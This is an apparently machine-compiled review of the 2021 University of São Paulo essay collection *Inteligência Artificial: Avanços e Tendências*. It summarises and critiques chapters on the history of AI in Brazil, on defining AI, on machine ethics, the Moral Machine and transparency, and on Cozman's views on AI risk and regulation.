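# Inteligência Artificial: Avanços e Tendências (2021), the University of São Paulo book edited by Fabio Cozman, Ary Plonski and Hugo Neri

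## What is the book, who made it and who has used it?

*Inteligência Artificial: Avanços e Tendências* ("Artificial Intelligence: Advances and Trends") is a collection of essays in Portuguese that the Institute of Advanced Studies of the University of São Paulo (IEA-USP) published in 2021. Its 16 chapters and afterword, by 30 authors, fill more than 400 pages. The institute issued it as a free PDF (DOI 10.11606/9786587773131, ISBN 978-65-87773-13-1). Its Creative Commons licence (BY-NC-SA) lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and share any adaptation on the same terms.

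Cozman, Plonski and Neri (2021) trace the book to a meeting on interdisciplinary dialogue about AI, which the Institute of Advanced Studies at the University of São Paulo (IEA-USP) organised with the university's office for research. IEA-USP then produced the book with the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI). FAPESP, the research agency of the state of São Paulo, and IBM supported the book and are also the university's partners in C4AI.

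Fabio Cozman, a professor at USP's engineering school with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, directed C4AI when the book appeared and still did in 2024, according to the author note in Costa and Cozman (2024). Guilherme Ary Plonski, of USP's faculty of economics and administration, directed the institute at the time and co-wrote a history of it with Cytrynowicz, *Advanced in what?*. Hugo Neri was a postdoctoral researcher at the engineering school and contributed to three chapters and the afterword.

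The introduction has two chapters, one by Cozman and Neri on how to define AI and one on the history of the field in Brazil. Three parts follow. "Ethics and Aesthetics" has four chapters. Teixeira Coelho writes on whether a machine can have morals, Marcelo Finger on what a buyer of AI really gets, and Bruno Moreschi on how computer vision interprets works of art. Didiana Prata and Giselle Beiguelman study how machines classify Instagram images from Brazil's 2018 presidential campaign. "Sciences" includes chapters on machines that generate scientific knowledge and on using networks to classify data. It also covers the humanities, with chapters by Veridiana Cordeiro on sociological theory and Alexandre Moreli on historians faced with huge digital archives.

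"Applied Social Sciences", the longest part, has six chapters, on the ethics of algorithms, law, the autonomy of machines, startups and public policy, retail, and finance and marketing. Cozman and colleagues acknowledge in their preface that two of the three cases in the finance and marketing chapter are analyses of large sets of structured data and do not properly use AI. The afterword is about AI during the covid-19 pandemic.

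### The history chapter

A few terms recur throughout the book. Symbolic AI manipulates symbols by explicit rules, usually rules of logic. Connectionist AI uses artificial neural networks, which are loosely modeled on the brain and trained on data. Machine learning is the broader term for methods that let a program improve at a task from data or experience, and deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse.

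Anna Helena Reali Costa, Leliane Nunes de Barros, Solange Oliveira Rezende, Jaime Simão Sichman and Neri wrote the history chapter of Cozman, Plonski and Neri's *Inteligência Artificial*, which has the most original data in the book. According to the chapter, Brazilian research moved from symbolic AI to machine learning at roughly the same pace as research in the rest of the world.

Brazilians came to AI through expert systems, programs that try to match a human specialist at one narrow task. An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules that specialists supply, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. MYCIN, an American system, used this design to diagnose bacterial diseases and propose treatments. Its successor, EMYCIN, separated the inference engine from the medical knowledge, so others could fill the empty "shell" with their own knowledge. Such shells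 sold well, but expert systems cost a lot to maintain, could not learn, and made gross mistakes when a query was unusual.

Brazil had a little AI research before the boom. Emmanuel Lopes Passos defended the country's first master's dissertation in the field, on automatic theorem proving, at the Catholic university in Rio de Janeiro in 1971. But there was no national meeting until 1984. That year Philippe Navaux, who ran the graduate programme in computing at the federal university in Porto Alegre, suggested holding one to his colleagues Antonio Carlos Rocha Costa and Rosa Maria Vicari. They organised the first Brazilian Symposium on Artificial Intelligence (SBIA) in Porto Alegre, where many of the country's AI pioneers met for the first time. The programme committee had 35 researchers from ten institutions, and the programme had 14 papers on subjects such as logic programming, theorem provers,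 expert systems and natural language processing.

According to the chapter, companies' share of participation rose from zero in 1984 to 14% in 1985 and 40% in 1986. Reali Costa and colleagues attribute the rise to the promise of expert systems. Interest in Brazilian-made software also grew after a law of October 1984 reserved the country's computer market for nationally owned firms until 1992.

Reali Costa and colleagues divide the 28 meetings held between 1984 and 2019 into three phases. In the table below, the average per meeting is their totals divided by the number of meetings.

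| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1984–1994 | 1995–2012 | 2013–2019 |
| Meetings | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Full papers | 364 | 378 | 556 |
| Papers per meeting | about 33 | about 38 | about 79 |
| Focus, in the chapter's terms | symbolic | symbolic and connectionist | connectionist |

The second phase began with a decision to make the meeting international. The 1994 meeting, in Fortaleza, adopted English, and 40% of the submissions came from abroad. From 1995 the German publisher Springer-Verlag issued the proceedings, and the organisers soon began meeting every two years to avoid competing with the Portuguese AI conference for authors. The third phase began with a merger with the neural networks community, which had held its own symposium since 1994. The two communities first met side by side in 2002, and in 2012 they formed a single annual conference, the Brazilian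 Conference on Intelligent Systems (BRACIS). IBM's research laboratory in Brazil hosted it in 2018, which the chapter describes as a welcome sign of closer ties with industry.

In Phase I, the most common subjects were knowledge representation, with an emphasis on logic, and natural language. By Phase III, machine learning had become the most common subject. Across all the meetings, 29.9% of papers were on machine learning, 24.6% on knowledge representation and 10.6% on natural language processing.

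The shift is real, but the merger must account for some of it. A conference that absorbs the neural-network community will publish more papers on neural networks even if its other members don't change what they work on. "Connectionist" is also a looser label for Phase III than it looks, because the authors count machine learning, much of which doesn't use neural networks.

The chapter's second body of evidence partly avoids this problem because it does not depend on one conference. Reali Costa and colleagues took the abstracts of papers by Brazilian researchers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic texts, and sorted them into ten subareas of AI. They then drew a network linking each researcher to every subarea in which he or she had published. The network has 5,021 researchers and 7,509 links, or about 1.5 links per researcher, so at least half of the researchers must have been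 linked to only one subarea.

The network is divided into five periods. Up to 2012, it has three separate clusters. Search, planning, knowledge representation and logic form one, robotics, computer vision and applications form another, and machine learning and multi-agent systems form a loose third. Natural language processing is detached from all three. Between 2013 and 2018, the separate clusters disappear and all the subareas become connected. In 2019 and 2020, machine learning is the largest and most central subarea, while knowledge representation and planning are at the margin.

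This agrees with the conference figures and is probably better evidence than they are, but the authors judge size and centrality by looking at pictures and print no centrality scores. They also do not report how often abstracts were sorted incorrectly.

Four of the five authors (all but Neri) had coordinated editions of the conference whose growth they describe, and Sichman took part in the move to an international publisher. They are therefore well placed to explain the organisers' decisions, but less likely to ask whether the conference was any good. The chapter contains almost nothing on the quality or influence of the papers.

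In 2000 Cozman and Alexandre Linhares published the first articles by Brazilian authors in the *Artificial Intelligence Journal*, which had been the field's leading periodical since 1970. Brazilians have published an estimated four or five articles a year there since, according to the chapter. In 2019 Cozman became the sixth person to receive the Brazilian AI community's prize for scientific merit.

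### Winters, rankings and a forecast

The chapter's account of AI in the wider world is more conventional, and historians have challenged one point in it. Reali Costa and colleagues write that in the 1970s AI funding almost vanished, research declined and the community shrank. *Um panorama da História da Inteligência Artificial* (Sobreira, 2025) describes the historian Thomas Haigh's case against this "first AI winter". Haigh accepts that large agencies in the United States and Britain cut their support for the leading centres, but smaller centres took up the work. He found that the number of publications on AI kept growing, and that membership of the main American computing society's special interest group on AI never dropped.

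Part of Haigh's evidence comes from a Google tool that counts how often a phrase occurs in print, which is a poor measure of research. His membership figures are harder to dismiss, and the chapter gives no numbers to counter them. The evidence therefore seems to support a loss of funding but not a shrinking research community. Brazil's record fits the sceptics' view rather well, since SBIA met every year from 1984 to 1996, including during the second slump, which the chapter dates from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

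Anyone quoting the chapter should also check its details. The rows in its table of papers from the American AI association's first conference, in 1980, add up to 48, but the note below the table gives the total as 95. The chapter also dates the program AlphaGo's victory over a world champion at the board game Go to January 2016, but the match took place that March.

Reali Costa and colleagues cite a survey in the magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP* of May 2020, which ranked Brazil twelfth in the world for AI research, with 1,236 publications in 2018. Their chapter is right that the next few places were within reach, since Canada, in eleventh place, had 1,361, Australia 1,521 and Italy 1,525. The leaders were much further ahead, with 8,649 publications for the United States and 14,475 for China, nearly twelve times Brazil's output. Within Brazil, USP ranked first with 860 papers between 2014 and 2018,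 against 395 for the State University of Campinas in second place.

This ranking counts papers without weighting them by how much they were used, and it describes 2018. Reali Costa's lecture slides at USP still repeated the twelfth place in 2023, from the same issue of the magazine. The slides also put USP fifth among the world's universities for AI talent, from a 2018 Chinese report.

Brazil's standing in AI research had not led to comparable commercial success. No Brazilian firm had appeared in the annual list of the hundred leading AI companies that the American firm CB Insights began publishing in 2017. The only Latin American company listed was NotCo, a Chilean maker of plant-based food. A 2018 survey ranked Brazil seventeenth by number of startups working only on AI. A later chapter, by Fernando Martins and Neri, discusses what the state might do about this.

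At the end of the history chapter, Reali Costa and colleagues suggest that researchers will have to return to symbolic methods and combine them with neural networks, because deep learning needs large amounts of data whereas a person can learn from a single experience. After the arrival of ChatGPT, Reali Costa and Cozman again expect such combinations to receive more attention in *O futuro da pesquisa em inteligência artificial*, though they now place this in the more distant future.

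### Reception

There is very little evidence of who has read the book. Searches for its title, its DOI and the titles of three of its chapters found no reviews, reports of a launch, or download or citation counts. The book may still have been read, since these searches would miss reading lists behind university logins and a free PDF can circulate widely without leaving much trace, but there is no evidence that it is a standard reference.

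The only clear sign of use comes from Portugal. The library of Universidade Lusófona lists the book in its guide *Revistas Eletrónicas, Ebooks e Portais por área temática*, among about twenty open-access e-books on AI that include well-known English textbooks on deep learning and reinforcement learning. The guide gives the year as 2022 instead of 2021, so anyone searching by date could miss the book. A librarian evidently thought it worth offering to students, but the listing doesn't show that a course relies on it.

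Sobreira's article, however, is weak evidence that the book has not become a usual source among Brazilian historians. It is a survey in Portuguese, published in a Brazilian journal, of the history of AI and its uses for historians. The book has a chapter on each of those subjects, but neither chapter is in the article's list of references.

In citation searches, the book can be confused with an AI dossier published in May 2021 by the institute's journal, *Estudos Avançados*, as the main dossier of issue no. 101. According to Meckien (2021), in *Current status, perspectives, and challenges of artificial intelligence*, the dossier has nine articles by 17 researchers from four Brazilian universities and is intended for readers outside the field. Cozman wrote the opening article, on two styles of AI research, and Sichman and Finger, who are both in the book, also contributed. Most of the other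 authors are not in the book. One of these is Vicari, the co-founder of SBIA, who wrote on how the field has changed since its beginnings.

The two publications came from the same institute in the same year, cover the same subject and share three authors, but they have no articles in common. A citation of "Cozman 2021" or "Finger 2021" may therefore refer to either publication. For example, Finger's article in the journal is about processing Portuguese by computer, while his article in the book is about what organisations take on when they buy AI.

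## What does Cozman say AI is, and what does he expect of it?

Cozman's 2021 article in *Estudos Avançados* compares two styles of AI research. His chapter with Neri, the first after the book's preface, asks a more basic question in its title, *O que, afinal, é Inteligência Artificial?* ("What, after all, is artificial intelligence?"). It begins with Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight's textbook, whose 1991 edition opens with the same question. Rich and Knight answered that AI studies how to make computers do things that people, at the moment, do better.

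Because of the words "at the moment", what counts as AI under this definition changes over time. Once programmers have put the rules of a task into code, people tend to find the task banal and stop counting it as intelligent. An earlier article, *O futuro da (pesquisa em) inteligência artificial* (Cozman, 2020), reports that in 2011 programs correctly recognised fewer than 75% of the objects in ImageNet, a collection of pictures used in an international competition. By 2020 they recognised about 97%, compared with about 95% for people. Read literally, Rich and Knight's definition would have excluded image recognition from AI just as it became the field's best-known success.

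Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of the mid-1990s, which became standard, defines AI in four ways, as systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. The human and rational definitions differ because people are not always rational. A program that imitates people well has to reproduce some of their mistakes, while a rational program follows principles such as the rules of logic or probability. Cozman and Neri do not choose among the four definitions. They also call it naive to define AI as building artefacts that behave intelligently, because that leaves "intelligent" undefined.

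Cozman and Neri instead describe AI by what its programs do, which is to represent and reason about knowledge and beliefs, make decisions, learn, and interact with their environment. A program, running on a digital computer, must do all or at least some of these things with a high level of sophistication. They admit that this is still vague, but think it makes the scope of the field reasonably clear.

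### Testing the definition

Cozman and Neri want the definition to filter out hype. They complain about news of "intelligent" air conditioners and AI-based ice cream. They also say that the effects of smart cameras are surprising but can hardly be mistaken for intelligence.

An air conditioner measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches itself on or off. In a minimal sense, it represents a fact, makes a decision and acts on its environment. Cozman and Neri's definition excludes it from AI only by requiring sophistication, and they don't say how much is enough. If that standard rises as machines improve, their definition changes over time, much as Rich and Knight's does.

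The smart camera is harder to classify, because Cozman and Neri dismiss it as an example of AI but three pages later name detecting faces in photographs as an activity intrinsically linked to intelligence, at which machines have matched or beaten people. Many smart cameras detect faces. They do it very well, using a function learned from data, so they seem to be AI by the working definition.

A coding agent of 2026 meets the definition more easily. To fix a fault in a program, it reads the code, plans a change, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It clearly makes decisions and interacts with its environment. It is less obvious that it represents knowledge, because what it has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights rather than as written facts and rules. Most of its learning took place in training, and the weights usually stay fixed while it works, although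 it can use what it finds along the way. But the definition requires only some of the activities, so these doubts would not exclude it. The definition works well for the most capable systems but poorly for household gadgets, which were the reason for having a filter.

### Three axes

Cozman and Neri treat search, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, as one technical pillar of AI, beside optimisation and statistical estimation. Books on AI have traditionally started with search, and the pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell thought that solving problems intelligently was basically a matter of searching. Cozman and Neri object that search is now routine throughout computing, including in programs that nobody would call intelligent.

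Their examples, web search and search in online shops, weaken the point a little, because looking up a document that matches a query is a different problem from finding a sequence of actions. Route planners would have been a better example, since they search for sequences of actions and few people think of them as AI.

Cozman and Neri organise AI around three axes: knowledge representation, decision-making and learning. Older disciplines also study these topics, such as epistemology and logic for the first, economics and psychology for the second, and statistics and pedagogy for the third. AI adds a concern with computation. A formal language for stating arguments is of little use in AI unless a computer can work through the arguments quickly, and a method for calculating probabilities must process large amounts of data in reasonable time.

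**Knowledge representation** ranges from logical formulas to probabilities. One common tool is the ontology, a description of concepts and how they are related, such as species and the groups they belong to. Another is the knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as triples of subject, predicate and object. Cozman and Neri give the example ⟨Paris, capital-of, France⟩. Some knowledge graphs hold millions of triples, and programs use them to answer questions. To find the capital of France, a program looks for a triple that ends in "capital-of, France" and returns its first term.

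AI researchers use "knowledge" more loosely than philosophers, whose most widely accepted definition, according to Cozman's 2020 article, is justified true belief. AI researchers often represent what an agent believes without asking whether it is true. Much of what people believe is also hard to write down. If someone says that a medal didn't fit in a suitcase because it was small, listeners know that "it" means the suitcase, because they know about medals and suitcases.

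**Decision-making** may concern a single choice, a sequence of actions (a "plan" or "policy"), or several agents negotiating with one another. In all these cases, Cozman and Neri write, the dominant approach comes from economics. The agent's preferences are numbers, its uncertainty takes the form of probabilities, and it looks for the action with the highest expected utility. They give the rule only in words. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

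EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the value of that outcome to the agent.

This example is not in the chapter, and its numbers are invented. A program must decide whether to warn a coastal town about a storm surge that has a 10% chance of happening.

| | Surge (10%) | No surge (90%) | Expected utility |
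|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | −20 | −5 | −6.5 |
| Do not warn | −200 | 0 | −20 |

The expected utility of warning is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × (−5) = −6.5, which is better than the −20 for not warning, so the program warns the town even though a surge is unlikely. With these values, it would warn whenever the chance of a surge was above about 2.7%. Data on past storms can supply the probability, but a person has to decide that an unannounced surge is forty times as bad as a false alarm.

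**Learning** has received the most attention. Early researchers wanted programs that improved through any kind of experience, including a teacher's instructions. Cozman and Neri write that learning now consists almost entirely of extracting patterns from large datasets. In deep learning, the program estimates a function that connects many inputs to many outputs, such as the words of a text to the words of its summary.

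Machine translation shows the change. Cozman (2020) recalls that until about 1995, researchers tried to have programs analyse a sentence's grammar and then its meaning before translating it. They got better results by collecting a huge number of translated texts and estimating which English words go with which Portuguese ones. Cozman was surprised by how intelligent a program could seem without understanding what it was doing.

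The last two areas the chapter covers are interaction with the world and the relation between AI and society. Interaction with the world includes robots and programs that make suggestions to a human operator and accept corrections. Cozman and Neri call the relation between AI and society a further essential axis.

The axes sort techniques well, but not present-day systems. A large language model, for example, acquires knowledge by learning and can then use it to choose actions, without a separate component for each axis.

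The chapter has very little on risk. In one sentence, Cozman and Neri say that the practical success of AI has sharpened concerns about privacy and democratic control, autonomous weapons and the job market. They also mention in passing that society is terrified by apocalyptic prospects while marveling at the promised gains in well-being and productivity. They don't discuss whether these fears are justified.

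### The covid-19 afterword

In the afterword, Plonski, Cozman and Neri say more about what AI fails to do. They wrote it in early 2021, when covid-19 had killed more than two million people in a year, and they describe how expectations of AI rose and fell during the pandemic.

In March 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni co-wrote an opinion article in *Wired* predicting that AI could do "a world of good" in the race for a vaccine. A month later the OECD stated that AI played a key role in every aspect of the response to the pandemic. By July, an article on The Conversation described the results as largely disappointing, and few projects had made any practical difference. The pandemic had also disrupted AI programs outside medicine, such as those that detected fraud or managed stock, because people had suddenly changed their behaviour.

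In the *Financial Times* in September, the investor and biologist Nathan Benaich explained the disappointment. Unlike Go, an epidemic has no clear rules or fixed structure. Scientists only partly understood the new disease, and there was too little good biological and clinical data to train on. Governments' hopes for AI in contact tracing faded for similar reasons.

The afterword's best evidence is a systematic review in the medical journal *BMJ*, which covered 107 studies describing 145 predictive models. The editors take its findings from an editorial of January 2021 in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Researchers had described their models poorly and trained them on small or low-quality datasets, which created a high risk of bias. Such a model may therefore be much less accurate than reported when a doctor uses it with new patients. Most of the afterword's other sources are opinion pieces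 and journalism, which are better evidence that the mood changed than of how well particular systems worked.

As a remedy, the editors endorse two sets of guidelines from the autumn of 2020. SPIRIT-AI covers what the protocol of a clinical trial involving AI should include, and CONSORT-AI covers how researchers should report the results. For example, CONSORT-AI requires researchers to state which patients and which data they included and excluded. This would make trials easier to judge. But the review's criticisms are about how researchers built and described predictive models, and most of that work happens before any trial begins, so the guidelines would help only with models that reach a trial.

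Plonski, Cozman and Neri compare AI to an adolescent who is full of energy and eager to change the world, but who resists rules and doesn't yet grasp the consequences of those changes. Cozman used a similar image in his 2020 article, where he joked that people might one day discuss how to teach adolescent machines, but added that this was a long way off.

The afterword describes the AI of 2021 as being at the stage of narrow AI, designed for specific problems such as recognising faces or winning at Go. General AI, which is still hypothetical, would act intelligently across a broad range of tasks, react to the unexpected in complex environments and exercise judgement. The editors write that experts expect it at some point this century, but they give no probability and link to an OECD publication without naming the experts. The forecast is also very hard to prove wrong, because it has almost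 eighty years to run. The two categories already fit existing systems badly, since a language model that can write software, summarise a contract and translate a letter is not designed for one specific problem.

The editors expect AI to help more with later pandemics, and possibly with covid-19, if people combine it with human intelligence. They call covid-19 a "syndemic", a disease whose effects depend on other illnesses and on social conditions, which suggests that better prediction alone would not have been enough.

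### Catastrophe and everyday harm

Cozman had written about risk at much greater length in his 2018 essay "Inteligência Artificial: uma utopia, uma distopia", published in the journal TECCOGS. The essay sorts opinions about AI into imagined futures, two of them catastrophic. In one, machines do terrible harm because they malfunction or are malicious. In the other, a superintelligence far surpasses people, who become as useless and annoying to it as a swarm of mosquitoes. It decides on purely rational grounds to destroy them, perhaps to avoid sharing energy.

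Cozman calls both closer to thought experiments than to real possibilities, because the AI of 2018 could not plan on a global scale, negotiate with sophistication or take over equipment that could harm large populations. This part of his argument is weaker now, since AI agents in 2026 can plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

Cozman considers a catastrophe improbable, but his main reason for giving other dangers attention first is that society would very probably have reached one of several subtler dystopias before a catastrophe could happen. In some, people lose control as machines violate their privacy, discriminate against them or make decisions nobody can explain. In others, the job market becomes a permanent humiliation, with workers moving from one profession to the next as machines become able to do their work, or a small group that owns the machines takes most of the income.

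This is a good reason to study everyday harms, but it doesn't show that dealing with them would prevent a catastrophe. That depends on whether the same safeguards work against both. Rules that force companies to explain automated decisions might help people notice a dangerous system, but rules on the use of personal data probably wouldn't. The argument also holds only if the decline is gradual enough for people to respond. Some of the "subtler" harms are enormous too, since Cozman's list includes missiles fired by mistake and a series of failures that causes a war or an epidemic.

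Cozman's view of superintelligence had barely changed by 2024, when he and Costa wrote that predictions of conscious machines, and of superintelligent machines causing catastrophes, are for the moment closer to science fiction than to the science and technology of AI. They give no new argument for either judgement. In *A sociedade precisa se preparar para usar a IA como uma revolução* (Jornal da USP, 2023), Cozman warned of the misuse of private data, decisions made without telling anyone, inaccurate medical analyses and excessive automation, and urged society to prepare to use AI as a "positive revolution".

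### Regulation

Cozman has consistently warned against excessive regulation. His "realistic utopia" in TECCOGS has laws that protect privacy and prevent discrimination without blocking innovation, and machines that still make mistakes, but far fewer than people do. His "realistic dystopia" for Brazil begins with professions resisting AI. He argues that if medical associations banned the automatic analysis of X-rays, Brazilian companies could not develop the technology. Patients, many of whom have no access to a doctor, would soon send their X-rays abroad. In this scenario, inequality then grows, and an inefficient, opaque government tries to correct it through high taxes.

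The example is persuasive about a total ban, but less so about stricter rules. The covid-19 models show why a health service might want such rules. Requiring proper testing before doctors use a system would delay bad products without keeping good ones off the market. The book's editors ask for something close to this when they endorse the trial guidelines.

By 2024 the emphasis had shifted somewhat. Costa and Cozman expect concerns about AI to produce concrete laws in the near future, and companies to seek certification that their systems are socially acceptable. They think countries with a more cautious and considered approach will probably do better, and that countries that ban AI will be worse off economically and socially than those that adopt it with care. They offer no evidence for this comparison. In an interview with Jean-Pierre Briot, which Calvi (2024) presented in *Innovations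 et défis de l'intelligence artificielle au Brésil* that July, Cozman complained that Brazilians discussed at length how to regulate AI but said little about how to develop it locally.

The forecast of concrete laws has come only partly true in Brazil. The Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies was still considering it when the country's internet steering committee, CGI.br, published its *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025). The Chamber had still not made a decision in May 2026, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).

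### What changed

Cozman changed his mind more about what AI costs. In 2018 he wrote that AI was relatively cheap and needed only good ideas and good education. His 2020 article said that developing it basically required investment in people, which Brazil had to make anyway, and that the country's large population, single language and public health system gave it plenty of data. In 2024, Costa and Cozman describe large language models as extremely costly in computing and energy. They add that in about five years much of the most influential research had moved to a few companies, most of them American. They expect the gap between nations to widen in education, work and income as well as in computers. This undermines the earlier hope that Brazil could catch up mainly by training people, although Cozman still considers training essential.

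The success of language models also went against Cozman's expectations about research. In 2020 he predicted that better machine learning would not take AI to a new level unless learning was combined with decision-making and knowledge representation. Four years later, in the interview that Calvi presented, he told Briot that he didn't think anyone would have predicted the success of language models, given how they were built. But they still did not seem to him sufficient for sophisticated reasoning, which would need programs that build internal models of the world and reason about them with the help of explicit knowledge and logic.

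Systems based on language models have since become much better at reasoning, including in advanced mathematics, so Cozman probably underestimated them. Some also use outside tools such as calculators and proof checkers, and Costa and Cozman had predicted closer links with such auxiliary programs. A language model that sends its proof to a logical checker is a modest version of the combination Cozman had in mind.

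## What do the contributors argue about machine ethics, law and public policy?

Most of the contributors who write about ethics and law want more rules for AI than Cozman does. Teixeira Coelho, an emeritus professor at USP's school of communication and arts, instead criticizes the best-known question in machine ethics, whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. He thinks it is the wrong question to ask, and his chapter begins with an attack on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about it.

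### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people. Visitors to their website saw a car that could not avoid killing someone and chose between two outcomes, such as killing three passengers or three elderly pedestrians. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Worldwide, people most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

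Coelho first argues that the researchers sorted countries into three groups more or less arbitrarily. He questions why France is grouped with Latin American countries and Japan with Pakistan, and he suspects that ideas about race lie behind the separation of South America from North America and Europe.

Awad and colleagues gave each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents nine scores, one for the strength of each preference. A clustering algorithm then grouped the countries with the most similar scores, so the researchers did not choose the groups beforehand. The algorithm placed France near Latin America because French visitors gave similar answers, and it put Spain in the "Western" group with Portugal. The same groups appeared when the researchers used only the answers of people who had seen the pictures but not opened the written descriptions, so language is unlikely to explain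 the groups.

The researchers still had to use some judgement, because this kind of algorithm produces a tree and someone must choose where to cut it. They also chose the labels "Western", "Eastern" and "Southern". Coelho's charge is therefore partly justified for the number of groups and their names, but not for which countries are in them.

Coelho also objects to a question about whether the car should hit an executive or a homeless person. Finns were indifferent, while Colombians chose to hit the homeless person, and he suspects the question was meant to expose Colombians as prejudiced. Awad and colleagues found that people in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to save those of high status, which suggests a social explanation for the difference. Coelho can't remember whether the experiment also compared men with women or Black people with white people. Its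 nine factors included sex but not race.

He is more convincing when he says that the respondents did not represent their countries and had nothing at stake. Awad and colleagues concede that their sample was self-selected, and they advise policymakers not to treat the results as decisive.

### A car that hits nothing

Coelho's main argument, which doesn't depend on the quality of the survey, is that competent engineers will program a self-driving car to avoid hitting anything or anyone. He expects the remaining deaths to be about as rare as deaths in plane crashes, too few to justify a laborious search for moral rules. People don't agree on values anyway, he argues. He concludes that the engineers have a physics problem to solve and don't need to put any values into the car.

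The goal "hit nothing" determines what a car should do only when some action is sure to achieve it, and such certainty is rare in driving. Awad and colleagues point out that even when harm is only possible, a car has to divide the risk among the people on the road.

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. The numbers below are invented, and give the deaths per ten million such manoeuvres.

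| Car's position | Cyclists | Passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Further out | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In either position the car will almost always hit nothing. Moving out saves one life overall but triples the risk to the passengers. Someone has to decide whether only the total number of deaths matters, or also who bears the risk. The car could slow down and make everyone safer, but the only way to avoid all risk is not to drive. The choice still matters even though crashes are rare, because small risks add up over billions of journeys.

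Coelho could reply that the Moral Machine did not measure this. Every death in its scenarios was certain, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic. How people choose between two certain deaths may be a poor guide to how they would divide small risks. Coelho has a good case against using the survey to program cars, but he hasn't shown that engineers can program them without relying on values.

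### Ethics as habit

Coelho then asks whether a machine could have ethics at all. He follows Aristotle in seeing ethics as a lasting condition, formed by habit, that nobody can find in the instant of a crash. Habits are patterns, which machine learning is good at finding. He imagines a "Moral Watson", named after the IBM program that won a television quiz, which would absorb humanity's writings on ethics. But since people no longer agree on their basic values, such a machine could only impose its own.

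Self-driving cars would have one advantage over people, since each car could share what it learned from a mistake with all the others. Coelho still calls this mechanised habit rather than ethics, because the car has no consciousness.

This is hard to reconcile with what Coelho says about people. He quotes William James's estimate that at least 99% of human behaviour is automatic and habitual, and thinks it may be about right for ordinary people. If so, habit can't be what separates the machine from the driver. The distinction then depends entirely on consciousness, and Coelho doesn't explain why ethics requires it. By the end he partly abandons the distinction, writing that artificial ethics differs little from today's human ethics, which in his view aims to govern people and no longer to find the truth. That makes a moral machine quite attainable, but mainly because he has lowered the standard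 for ethics.

### What a buyer of AI takes home

Marcelo Finger's chapter began as an improvised talk at the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts. He had listened to a day of presentations praising legal technology and thought they were too optimistic.

Finger argues that a buyer of AI also takes on retraining staff. Seventy years of automation did not abolish employment, but people's schooling improved greatly over the same period. AI requires university-level training, and Finger admits that a driver who loses work to automation may never become a software developer. New jobs in collecting and cleaning data won't solve this, since people without training will get the badly paid ones.

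The second cost is labelled data, which is scarce and expensive. Businesses tend to think they have plenty of data, but it is raw. To teach a program to pick out the main people and companies in a text, specialists first have to mark them by hand in many other texts.

Finger's third subject is misuse. He doubts that accidents will stop self-driving cars, because ordinary cars kill many people and nobody bans them. He worries more that criminals could seize 200 cars and drive them at a parliament, or take a passenger to the edge of a cliff and demand a payment within 60 seconds. Deepfakes can also be misused. A museum in Florida used the technique to let visitors talk to a simulated Salvador Dalí, but others could use it to disrupt an election.

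Finger therefore expects that fear of misuse, rather than frustration, would cause the next AI winter. Earlier winters came when the technology disappointed people, but deep learning has surprised even veterans like him.

Finger's forecast assumes that frightened people can refuse the technology, as a passenger can refuse a driverless taxi. But a job applicant can't refuse the software that an employer uses to sort applications, and Finger himself notes that the victims of biased scoring systems have no part in the decision to use them. Fear could limit such systems only through voters, courts and legislators. He may also have dismissed disappointment too quickly, since a technology can astonish researchers and still earn less than investors expected.

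By December 2026 there had been no new AI winter. Fear of AI had grown and led to demands for rules, but use and investment kept rising. In Brazil, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that companies had no general AI law to follow but faced strict demands from the electoral court for that year's elections.

Finger's point about labelled data has held up less well, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and can pick out the people and companies in a document without special training. Organisations still need specialists to check the answers, so part of the cost remains.

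### Transparency

Glauco Arbix, a sociologist who was responsible for AI and society at C4AI when the book appeared, argues in his title that algorithms are not intelligent and have no ethics, but we do. He begins with deep learning, in which a network adjusts its own rules as it learns, and often even its designers can't reconstruct how it reached a result.

The result still depends on human choices. A bank that automates its lending has to decide what makes a customer creditworthy, and may factor in its profit target or the applicant's age, sex and schooling. The data can also contain past discrimination, which training can amplify. A rejected applicant cannot check any of this. Arbix concludes that designers have a duty to explain to the public how their systems work, and that their responsibility increases as the systems become more autonomous.

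He doesn't trust companies' ethics codes to achieve this, because the codes have no means of enforcement. He wants a law that protects society without inhibiting scientific creativity, audits that let users or public officials test and correct a system, and expert committees with the power to stop a project.

Arbix acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that the same complexity makes deep learning both accurate and opaque. Decision trees are easier to follow, but a hospital that switched to them might diagnose fewer patients correctly. He leaves open whether accuracy can compensate for a lack of transparency.

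An auditor can test a network without understanding it, for example by submitting thousands of pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the decisions. This would expose some kinds of discrimination, although it wouldn't tell an applicant why the bank rejected the application. Transparency has limits too, because a bank could publish a clear but unfair rule.

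### Law for AI and AI for law

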